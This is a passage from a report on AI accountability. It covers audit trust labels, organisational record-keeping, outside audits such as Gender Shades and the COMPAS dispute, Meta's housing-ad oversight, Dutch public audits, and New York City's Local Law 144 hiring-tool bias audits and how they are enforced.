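The label has the same effect on an individual user in all three cases, an increase of 40 percentage points. With the strict auditor's label, people avoid unsafe systems 68% of the time, compared with 54% with the lenient auditor's. With the third label, people use safe and unsafe systems equally often. Untrustworthy websites were more likely to display TRUSTe's privacy seal, so the seal would have led visitors towards those sites if it raised their trust as the AI label did.

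Researchers could test for warranted trust by giving people systems of varying quality, known only to the researchers, with the labels a real certifier would give them, and seeing whether people choose the better ones. This requires an independent measure of quality, which is often unavailable for AI systems.

### How record-keeping changes the organisation

Record-keeping can also change the company that has to do it. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, build on an idea from the 1990s. Philip Agre used "capture" for the way organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it. Chappidi and colleagues use "accountability capture" for the same process when the purpose is to keep records that someone can use to hold the organisation to account. It has five stages, which might go as follows for a vendor that has to document its bias tests:

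1. Analysis: the vendor decides which parts of its testing matter, such as the data, the result and who approved it.
2. Articulation: it turns these into a form with fixed fields and a fixed order.
3. Imposition: managers require a completed form before every release.
4. Instrumentation: software starts to log each test, and engineers adapt how they work to what it logs.
5. Elaboration: managers and auditors analyse the records, and may find other uses for them, such as judging the engineers.

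A documentation form can improve testing because engineers must run a test before they can enter its result. But they may not record doubts that fit none of the form's fields. They may also run a test the tool might fail informally first, and log it only if the tool passes.

Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems, in 21 countries. Of their organisations, 87% recorded information about their system automatically and 47% kept some records by hand. The most common purpose was an internal one, monitoring or improving performance (74%). In 16% of cases, the organisation had to record something it would rather not have.

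Of the respondents, 58% agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and most of those considered the changes positive. Some colleagues had become more careful or had started to take documentation seriously. But 23% said that employees had tried to resist or evade the system. One respondent described staff who altered information in bulk to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. An auditor who looked only at the current records would have seen nothing wrong, but storing every earlier version would make this much easier to detect.

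Employees can respond in the same way when the records are about them. Chappidi and colleagues give the example of companies that count office visits by entry-card swipes. Some employees began to swipe in and leave soon after. Amazon reportedly responded by counting only visits of at least two hours, which made its records more detailed but did not necessarily increase the work done in the office.

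The survey shows that such problems occur, but its percentages are rough. Respondents came from an online panel, most had five years' experience or less, and they reported what they had noticed about their colleagues. People who falsify records try to hide it, so 23% may be too low. The survey also didn't include a comparison with organisations that keep few records, and because most record-keeping served internal purposes, legal duties might have different effects.

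### Measuring harm

These studies counted disclosures, downloads, remarks and opinions. None measured whether documentation reduced harm, such as people being wrongly refused jobs, which is much harder to observe. An increase in any of the things they counted could reduce harm, but only if somebody uses the information to choose a better system, repair a faulty one or penalise its developer.

A direct test would track what happens to people. The EU's December 2027 deadline for hiring tools offers an opportunity for such a test, because tools already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly. Researchers could compare how often new and exempt tools reject older applicants, before and after the deadline. The comparison would be imperfect, since newer tools may be better for other reasons and some vendors may delay redesigns to stay exempt. It would also require applicants'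 ages and the tools' decisions from before the deadline, which vendors that keep no logs today will be unable to supply later.

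## Audits of deployed systems begun by outsiders or after harm

Academics, journalists and campaigners can study how an AI system treats people without the developer's permission or access to its files, if they can query the system or have a record of its decisions. Courts and public audit offices also examine systems in use, often after a scandal, and can demand documents that a researcher would not see.

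### How an uninvited audit works

An uninvited audit begins with a narrow question, such as whether a model gives a CV a lower score when the name on it is a woman's. The auditor then does four things:

1. Builds a test. This can be a set of cases with known answers, or sets of profiles that differ in only one detail.
2. Runs the test on the live system. On social media, according to *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), auditors either program bots to behave like users or recruit volunteers.
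3. Compares the results for different groups.
4. Publishes the findings, sometimes after warning the company.

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, show why matched profiles are useful. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to rate 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district on a scale of 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants if only a 5 counted as a pass, but less often if a 4 was enough. Neither result could show whether the model was biased, because the groups might have differed in their qualifications.

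The team then made eight copies of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders. The copies differed only in names, pronouns and similar clues, so only those clues could explain a difference in scores. Eight language models scored the copies and generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White ones.

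This method can miss bias too. A tool that deletes names before scoring would pass even if it gave lower scores for details that correlate with race or age. Gaebler and colleagues built the screening procedure themselves, so their results do not apply to any vendor's product.

Some audits aim to find problems without measuring how common they are. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents personas of different races, genders and political views and had them make everyday choices. They found 506 situations in which the groups chose differently. For example, very conservative personas tended to avoid completing the census online. But the team dropped situations that showed little difference and tried again up to three times, so the count does not measure how often such bias occurs.

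If auditors can't use bots to observe the relevant decisions, the people affected can sometimes demand their own records. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) used data that Uber drivers in the UK had requested under data protection law. The records covered 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers and showed that pay fell and Uber's share rose after the company introduced dynamic pricing.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

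The best-known uninvited audit is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). In April and May 2017, it tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In two existing sets of test photographs, about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, so a product could score well while failing on darker faces. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist classified their skin types.

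All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. The pattern held even among South African politicians, whose portraits were comparable to the European ones, so the lower quality of some African parliaments' portraits does not fully explain it. Among the South Africans, Microsoft's product made mistakes only on darker-skinned women.

The companies received the findings in December 2017 with company names removed, and the full version became public in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports a repeat of the test in August 2018 that added two companies.

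| Company | Named in the first audit? | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, 2018 | Errors on everyone, 2017 | Same, 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |

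The companies named in the first audit improved a lot, and in 2018 they all did better than Amazon and Kairos, which it had not named. This suggests that publicity worked, but the comparison is not a controlled trial. Nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved just as much from a worse start. Raji and Buolamwini also did not choose them at random. They picked Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit, so it had felt some of the pressure too. Kairos also misclassified only about 15 more of the roughly 270 darker-skinned women in the test than IBM did. Better evidence that the audit mattered is that IBM and Microsoft both mentioned it when they released their updates.

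IBM retested its software and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with the auditors' 17.0%, but it counted only answers the software gave with at least 99% confidence. The auditors left out photographs in which a product found no face, much as the hiring-tool vendor in the earlier example left out the 40 CVs that its tool could not read.

These error rates are now out of date, but later audits suggest that the improvement was narrow. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for White ones. *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024) tested gender classification again, using photographs of cricketers, and found that the products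 were still less accurate for women than for men from the same region. Among players from richer countries, the gap ranged from nearly 3% for Microsoft to nearly 10% for Face++. Companies may have fixed the failure that the first audit publicised without fixing similar ones. IBM also created a new problem when it tried to improve, because it built a more diverse dataset from Flickr photographs of people who had not agreed to be included.

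In June 2020, IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon paused sales to the police for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to them until there was a federal law. Campaigners and politicians had cited *Gender Shades* for two years by then, but the immediate cause was that summer's protests against police violence.

### The COMPAS dispute

The face-analysis companies did not seriously dispute that labeling a woman as a man is an error. But the auditor and the developer of COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, disagreed about what counted as unfair.

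In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the risk scores of thousands of people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Its reporters checked who had been rearrested within two years and published the data.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher risk score, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk score, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
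| Lower risk score, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Lower risk score, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |

ProPublica found that, among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had given higher risk scores to 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (45%), compared with 349 of 1,488 White defendants (23%). It concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black people.

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, found that among people with higher risk scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants were rearrested. It concluded that a score meant about the same thing for both groups, and that the program was therefore fair.

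Both calculations are correct, and both use the table above. Researchers including Alexandra Chouldechova soon proved that no program could normally satisfy both sides. Let p be the share of a group that is rearrested, v the share of its higher risk scores that prove right, and c the share of rearrested people who had a higher risk score. The share of people wrongly given a higher risk score, out of all those not rearrested, is then

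p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − v) ÷ v × c.

In Broward County, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants were rearrested. Suppose that, in both groups, a new program gave higher risk scores to 60% of the defendants who were rearrested, and 60% of the defendants with higher scores were rearrested. This would satisfy Northpointe, but the program would still wrongly give higher scores to 42% of the Black defendants who were not rearrested, compared with 26% of the White ones. The difference would disappear only if both groups had the same rearrest rate or the program never gave a higher score to anyone who was not rearrested.

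Better data would not have settled the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe. In 2019 Matias Barenstein found that ProPublica had kept too many rearrested people in its dataset, which inflated the overall rearrest rate from 36% to 45%. Correcting the mistake lowers the percentages that Northpointe relied on but hardly changes ProPublica's. Rearrest is also an imperfect measure of crime. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, some of the higher risk scores that rearrests seemed to confirm reflect that difference in policing.

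Auditors of a risk score must decide which errors matter more. A judge wants to know how likely a defendant with a high score is to reoffend, while a defendant who would not have reoffended cares about the chance of getting a high score anyway. No law or standard specified which errors to prioritize when ProPublica audited COMPAS, so ProPublica decided for itself. In July 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges keep using COMPAS but required a written warning that some studies had questioned its treatment of minorities.

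### Meta's housing ads

Auditors with legal backing can avoid such disputes if the parties agree on a criterion first. In June 2022 the US government accused Meta of showing housing ads to Facebook users in a discriminatory way. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a $115,054 penalty under the settlement, which was then the legal maximum. It also stopped using one advertising tool for housing ads and built a "Variance Reduction System".

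Meta's system compares the people who see an ad with those who could have seen it. If women make up half of the eligible audience but get 60% of the impressions (the times that Meta shows the ad), the variance is 10%. Meta then adjusts the advertiser's bids to reach more men. It does the same for race, which it estimates from surnames and postcodes. The settlement sets the share of ads that must stay below a given variance.

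Meta proposed and pays the reviewer, a consulting firm that also needed the government's consent. The firm's fifth report, Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), covers May to August 2024. These are the results for ads with more than 1,000 impressions:

| | Target | Reported by Meta | Recalculated by Guidehouse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variance by sex at most 10% | 91.7% of ads | 95.1% | 95.1% |
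| Variance by sex at most 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| Variance by race at most 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| Variance by race at most 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% | 68.8% |

Meta also met all four targets for ads with at least 300 impressions. The perfect agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta had supplied. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that Guidehouse had little ability to verify those totals, but it somewhat understates how much Guidehouse checked. Guidehouse also used invented data to examine Meta's sampling and race estimates, and it calculated that undersized samples and missing impressions could not have changed the verdict.

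Their more serious objection is to the criterion. Suppose half of the eligible audience are women, and Meta shows an ad for a flat once each to 600 men and 400 women. The variance is 10%. Meta could reduce it to zero by dropping 100 of the men and showing the ad a second time to 100 of the women. The ad would then reach 100 fewer men and no more women. An ad with 1,000 impressions also counts as much towards the targets as one with a million, so Meta could meet them by concentrating on small advertisers.

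Imana and colleagues then bought pairs of identical ads and ran one ad in each pair with the system and the other without it. The system reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. Guidehouse could not have found this, because it received no information on costs. A simpler method that split the budget between groups reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. The experiments required only the access that any advertiser has.

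The Justice Department announced in 2023 that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026, so any benefit after that date depends on what Meta does without oversight. Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, which is encouraging.

A legal order does not guarantee close scrutiny. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission required Facebook to have outsiders audit how it oversaw the security of other companies' apps. According to *Making Audits Meaningful* (Bloch-Wehba, Fernandez and Morar, 2020), the auditor's report referred only to Facebook's publicly available policies.

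### Public audit offices

Public audit offices have long examined how governments spend money, and some now examine government algorithms. The Netherlands had a strong reason to start early because its tax authority had falsely accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit reviewed nine algorithms that public bodies were using. It had already published its criteria, which covered governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT controls and ethics. Only three met all the basic requirements. The police, for example, had not checked for bias in a system that predicted where and when incidents were likely.

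The office can see government files but cannot order anybody to change an algorithm. It reports to parliament, which can put pressure on ministers. In 2024 it surveyed 70 public organisations and counted 433 AI systems. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems, and had entered only 5% of the systems in the public register. The survey covered different systems from the first audit, so it cannot show whether that audit improved the original nine, but the problems were still common.

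Another Dutch case shows that an audit can lead to compensation. The student finance agency, DUO, used a risk profile to decide which students to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from home. The profile was based on age, type of education and distance from the parents' address, but not ethnicity. In 2023 journalists reported that the agency disproportionately accused students from migrant families. The agency then gave outside auditors data and documentation, and Verma and colleagues report that the audits revealed discrimination. In November 2024 the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

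### Access, power and lasting effect

| | Uninvited audits | Meta's reviewer | Netherlands Court of Audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | The public product, public records or volunteers' data | Totals supplied by Meta, and tests of its method | Internal government files |
| Who chose the criterion | The auditor | The US government and Meta | The audit office |
| Power to compel change | None | A court could enforce the targets | None, but parliament can act |
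| Lasting effect | Large but narrow improvements in face analysis; a warning label for COMPAS | Meta met its targets in 2024; oversight was due to end in 2026 | Similar problems remained common in 2024 |

The court-backed reviewer had the narrowest question to answer, while uninvited auditors could choose their own questions but depended on others to act on their findings. The two kinds of audit can work well together, as Imana and colleagues suggest when they recommend adding test ads like theirs to the official review.

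### What uninvited audits say about accountability

Every uninvited audit can be seen as a sign that other oversight has failed. If companies had to test face-analysis software on different groups and report the results, researchers would not have needed to collect portraits of politicians to test it themselves. Metcalf and colleagues argue that outsiders can currently learn only what developers allow them to know or what they can work out from a system's outputs. Bloch-Wehba and colleagues note that researchers must "beg, plead, and grovel" for information that a regulator could require.

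But these audits are also the most independent. The company does not choose the auditor, pay it or decide when it visits. The French implant maker PIP could hide its industrial silicone because the certifier announced its visits, whereas a company that does not know about a test cannot prepare for it. An uninvited auditor can also question the official criterion, which Guidehouse had no mandate to do.

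Uninvited audits are good at finding problems that nobody was required to look for, but they are a poor substitute for oversight by someone with the power to have those problems fixed. Auditors who are independent of the company are not necessarily neutral. Journalists and academics get more attention for finding bias than for finding none, and no accrediting body checks their work.

Auditors can best guard against mistakes by publishing enough for others to repeat the audit. Because ProPublica released its data, Northpointe could reanalyse it and Barenstein could find the mistake. Many auditors share less. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that parts of an earlier audit's code were missing and had to be reconstructed, and that TikTok changed the structure of its pages several times during the new study. Unless auditors publish the videos TikTok recommended, nobody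 can later tell whether the algorithm changed or only the videos did.

### Legal risks and safe harbours

Uninvited auditors often have to break a company's terms of service, which may forbid fake accounts, automated data collection or attempts to get around safeguards. The company can close their accounts or sue them. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political ads with data from volunteers. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy.

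In the United States, researchers also used to worry about prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, but that risk has fallen. In 2020 a federal court ruled that academics who wanted to test job websites with fake profiles would not commit a crime just by breaking the sites' terms of service. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But that policy does not clearly cover tests for bias, and it does not prevent companies from suing.

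In 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI developers offer two kinds of safe harbour. The legal one would be a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the rules for reporting vulnerabilities. The technical one would protect researchers' accounts from suspension, for example by letting universities vouch for the researchers or by giving them an independent appeal.

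Developers can reasonably object that criminals would also claim to be researchers. The legal promise deals with this fairly well, because a court can look at what someone did, including whether they reported the flaw and avoided harming users. Account protection is harder because the developer has to decide while the suspicious activity is still going on. Voluntary promises are also weak because the company that an audit might embarrass writes the rules and can change them, whereas a law could set the same conditions for everyone.

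Both kinds of safe harbour would protect someone who tests a public chatbot, but neither would give researchers more access to a system than they already have. They would not help anyone examine a hiring tool that only employers can use, for example.

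## Mandatory audits in practice: hiring tools in New York and online platforms in the EU

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. Since August 2023, the EU has required its largest online platforms to undergo a yearly independent audit. Researchers have studied the New York law much more closely than the EU one. They have searched for the audits, recalculated the results and interviewed the auditors. The state has also examined how well the city enforces the law.

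### What Local Law 144 requires

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces Local Law 144 under rules that took effect on 5 July 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. The law covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to choose people for jobs or promotions in the city, including remote jobs that report to a New York office. They have three main duties:

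- An independent auditor must check the tool for bias by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, no more than a year before the employer uses it.
- The employer must publish a summary of the latest audit on its website.
- The employer must tell candidates in advance that it will use the tool, and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses.

The notice must also state that candidates can request a different selection process. However, the employer can refuse unless another law, such as a disability law, requires it to agree (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*).

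Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant. If it means one tool, an employer that ignored the law for a year would owe at most $547,500. The law gives applicants no right to sue.

The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a very poor result and keep using the tool, though it could still face a claim under other discrimination laws. The law's drafters hoped that publicity would reduce bias, because applicants could avoid employers with biased tools and vendors would compete to build fairer ones.

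### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%. The auditor divides each group's rate by the rate of the most successful group to get its impact ratio:

- Men: 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1
- Women: 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8

Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, which means that a hiring practice disadvantages a group, intentionally or not. The women's ratio in this example is exactly 0.8. If the tool had selected one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.78.

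The 0.8 threshold is only a rule of thumb. An employer can defend a lower ratio by justifying its selection method, and an employer with a higher ratio can still face a discrimination claim. Local Law 144 requires auditors to report the ratio but does not require them to compare it with 0.8.

Some tools score applicants without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median, which can miss differences among the top scorers. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are men, the ratio for getting an interview is 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33, but the employer could still publish the ratio of 1.

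### Null compliance

A tool falls under the law only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. The city's rules define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. For example, an employer that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight in its decision, and experience and education 30% each, needs an audit. A second employer that uses the same tool but gives the score 30% and experience 40% does not need one, and nobody outside the two companies can see the weights.

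*Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) attributes this definition partly to lobbying. In public comments on the draft rules, vendors of hiring tools asked for a narrower scope, and civil society groups wanted the "substantially assist" test removed. The test stayed in, and most companies came to consider their tools exempt.

About five months after the law took effect, 155 students posed as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers for Wright and colleagues. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Surveys suggest that hiring software is widespread, so these numbers look like mass disobedience. But they don't prove that any particular employer broke the law. An employer with nothing on its website might:

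- use no such tool
- use one and not know about the law
- have decided that its tool is out of scope
- still be looking for an auditor
- have an audit but keep it private to reduce its legal risk
- have sent its notices to applicants by email or post, which the law allows
- have published everything somewhere the students did not look.

Some of these are violations and others are not, and an outsider cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", a term that describes what the public knows about an employer rather than what the employer has done. Researchers can count the employers that visibly comply, but they cannot calculate a violation rate.

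The city could remove much of the ambiguity by requiring every large employer to state whether it uses a covered tool and, if it claims an exemption, why. A false statement would then be a violation that an inspector could prove.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish audit results, as economic theory predicts when published results can be used in court. A discrimination case can cost far more than the maximum fine for skipping the audit, and no federal body has promised to protect employers who publish a bad impact ratio. The students' search found 13 different audit reports with 386 impact ratios, of which 96% were above 0.8. These figures are hard to interpret because not every employer published, and those with worse results had the most reason not to.

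### What 116 published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to collect the audits. A team of six spent hundreds of hours over 18 months searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors, because the city keeps no central list. By November 2024 the team had found 44 reports from 31 organisations. The reports contained 116 audits, each covering one tool and one kind of job. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit.

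Even the published audits were hard to track over time. Some employers replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address. The team found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other 12 employers may have stopped using the tool, but readers cannot tell which ones did.

| Finding | Share of the 116 audits |
| --- | --- |
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
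| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
| Race or sex unknown for some applicants | 83% |
| No date given for the tool's first use, which the law requires | 86% |
| No job or position identified | 62% |

The 53% is compatible with the earlier finding that 96% of ratios were above 0.8, because one audit contains many ratios. If each ratio has a 4% chance of being below 0.8, an audit with 20 independent ratios has a 56% chance of containing at least one that low. A single low ratio, especially for a small group, may therefore be due to chance. However, all of the low ratios came from comparisons that involved race, and none from comparisons of men and women alone.

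Ratios above 1 should be impossible, since the auditor is supposed to divide by the highest rate. They appeared because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. The final rules let an auditor leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, according to the law firm Seyfarth. This avoids ratios based on a handful of people, but it leaves many reports without a ratio for Native American or Pacific Islander applicants.

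Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. Another 16% used "test data", which the law allows when there are too few real records, and the source was unclear in the remaining 9%. At least one auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Such an audit cannot detect bias, because random scores put about half of every large group above the median, giving each a ratio close to 1 whatever the tool does. Another set of test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

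The law also lets employers rely on an audit that contains little or none of their own data. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington reported such similar results for tools from the video-interview company HireVue that Gerchick and colleagues think the results probably came from the same calculations. An applicant who reads JetBlue's report may therefore be seeing mostly how the tool treated applicants to other employers, such as a bank.

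Companies sometimes made strong claims based on these documents. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the team found no published audit in which that auditor gave a failing result.

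### How missing data changes a result

The rules require auditors to state how many applicants they left out because their race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues use that number to work out how wrong an impact ratio could be. They suppose that all the unknown applicants belong to one group. The group's selection rate is lowest if the tool rejected all of them and highest if it selected all of them. If the group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and there are *x* unknown applicants, then

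s ÷ (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x).

Suppose that in the first example another 40 people applied without giving their sex. If all 40 were women, the women's selection rate could be as low as 40 ÷ 140, or 28.6%, if none of them were selected, and as high as 80 ÷ 140, or 57.1%, if all of them were. Dividing by the men's 50% gives an impact ratio between 0.57 and 1.14. The published figure of 0.8 could therefore come from a tool that clearly fails the four-fifths rule or from one that favours women.

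Checking how many of the 40 the tool selected would not settle the matter, because the auditor also needs to know the sex of those applicants. If the tool selected 18, for example, those 18 could all be men and the other 22 all women. The men's selection rate would then be 68 ÷ 118 and the women's 40 ÷ 122, and the ratio would again be 0.57.

Of the published ratios to which Gerchick and colleagues could apply the method, 70% could have been below 0.8. They admit that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all come from a single group, and when they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. This figure is more realistic, but it may be too low if people who expect discrimination are less willing to state their race. Several audits had far more unknown applicants than known ones, so readers can learn very little from their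 published ratios.

### How pooling hides a low ratio

The city's rules let an auditor combine records from different jobs and employers. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes how this can conceal bias, for example when a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The figures below are invented.

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Lower impact ratio |
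| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warehouse job | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.75 (White) |
| Finance job | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 (Black) |
| Both together | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.00 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, while the pooled figures show perfect equality.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4.2 million applications from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games. The applications were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Across all positions, pymetrics's models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. Relative to White applicants, the impact ratios were about 0.90 for Black applicants and 0.91 for Asian applicants, both above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80.

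The team then tested each position separately, counting it as having an adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after a correction for testing many positions. About 11% of the positions it could test had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and these positions received 26% of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5% and 15%. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the rate of the most successful group for each of these positions, nearly 41,000 more applications would have gone forward.

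The records predate Local Law 144 and come from many countries, so they don't show how tools treat New Yorkers today. About 60% of applicants had not given their race. But the study is strong evidence against relying on pooled audits, because pymetrics had tried to remove bias from every model and had published the reassuring pooled results. Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to measure each position separately. That leaves fewer applicants per test and makes small differences harder to detect, so publishing both pooled and per-position figures would be sensible.

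The study also found that the models rejected 10% of people who applied for four positions from all four, more than expected if the decisions had been independent. An employer that audits only its own applicants could not detect this harm, because it would not see that the same people were also being rejected elsewhere.

### What the auditors said

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. Most liked the law's aim but thought the law worked badly. One called it a "first pancake", meaning a first attempt that comes out wrong but has to be made before later ones.

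Auditors had major difficulty getting data. The law puts duties on the employer, but the vendor usually holds the records. One auditor called the vendor the only adversary in the process and had to be aggressive to get the data. Others ran into confidentiality agreements between vendors and their customers. Some clients handed over little at first and gave full access only after early results pointed to a problem.

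The auditors also said that results would be easy to manipulate. The city gives almost no guidance on which records to use, and one interviewee said an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Nobody admitted to doing this. The rules forbid auditors to guess applicants' race or sex, but interviewees reported that guessing still happened, often from names. One client with no data on sex had assumed an even split because the national population is roughly half male.

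The ban is sensible, given the ICO's doubts about guessed ethnicity, but auditors who obey it must drop everyone whose race is unknown, which causes the uncertainty described above. The best solution is for employers to ask applicants their race, explain why, and keep the answers from the people who make hiring decisions.

Interviewees disagreed about what an auditor is. Some only calculated the ratios, while others also helped clients prepare for the audit or fix the problems it found. Two thought giving such advice was incompatible with being an auditor and rejected the title. Many worked for companies they already had a relationship with. In some early audits, another department of the employer did the work, on the theory that it counted as independent.

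The interviews also contain the best evidence that the law did some good. One auditor said that clients had begun to think about responsible use of AI, and that the audit had forced them to put information about each system in a single document. Another saw the law as a "golden opportunity" to change an organisation. Auditors sell these audits, so they have an interest in believing this, and none of it shows that applicants fared better.

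### How the city enforced the law

In June 2025 DCWP's commissioner told the city council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). The commissioner also said that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination, that the previous administration had given it no new resources for the law, and that it would continue to put education first.

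The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work in December 2025. It covered the law's first two years and concluded that enforcement was "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings:

- The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring tools. It misdirected 75% of the calls, which never reached the department.
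- The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.
- The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

Because calls were misdirected, the lack of complaints is not evidence that employers were complying. Even routing every call correctly would not have helped much, because applicants who receive no notice have little reason to suspect that software was involved. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) similarly warns employers that violations often come to light only through systematic reviews.

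Nobody has proved the 17 possible violations. But the gap between one and 17 is hard to attribute to a lack of AI expertise, because checking whether a web page contains certain items mainly takes care and a good checklist. In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. According to DLA Piper, it promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and have them demonstrate their tools. Demonstrations would be a real improvement because an inspector could see how much weight a recruiter gives the score instead of relying on the employer's description.

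The department also got a new commissioner in 2026, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a bigger budget, more staff and a new research division, and that algorithmic decisions are one of its priorities. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department asks. In the autumn Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) separately orders a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees. Better enforcement will depend mainly on whether inspectors look at employers that have published nothing.

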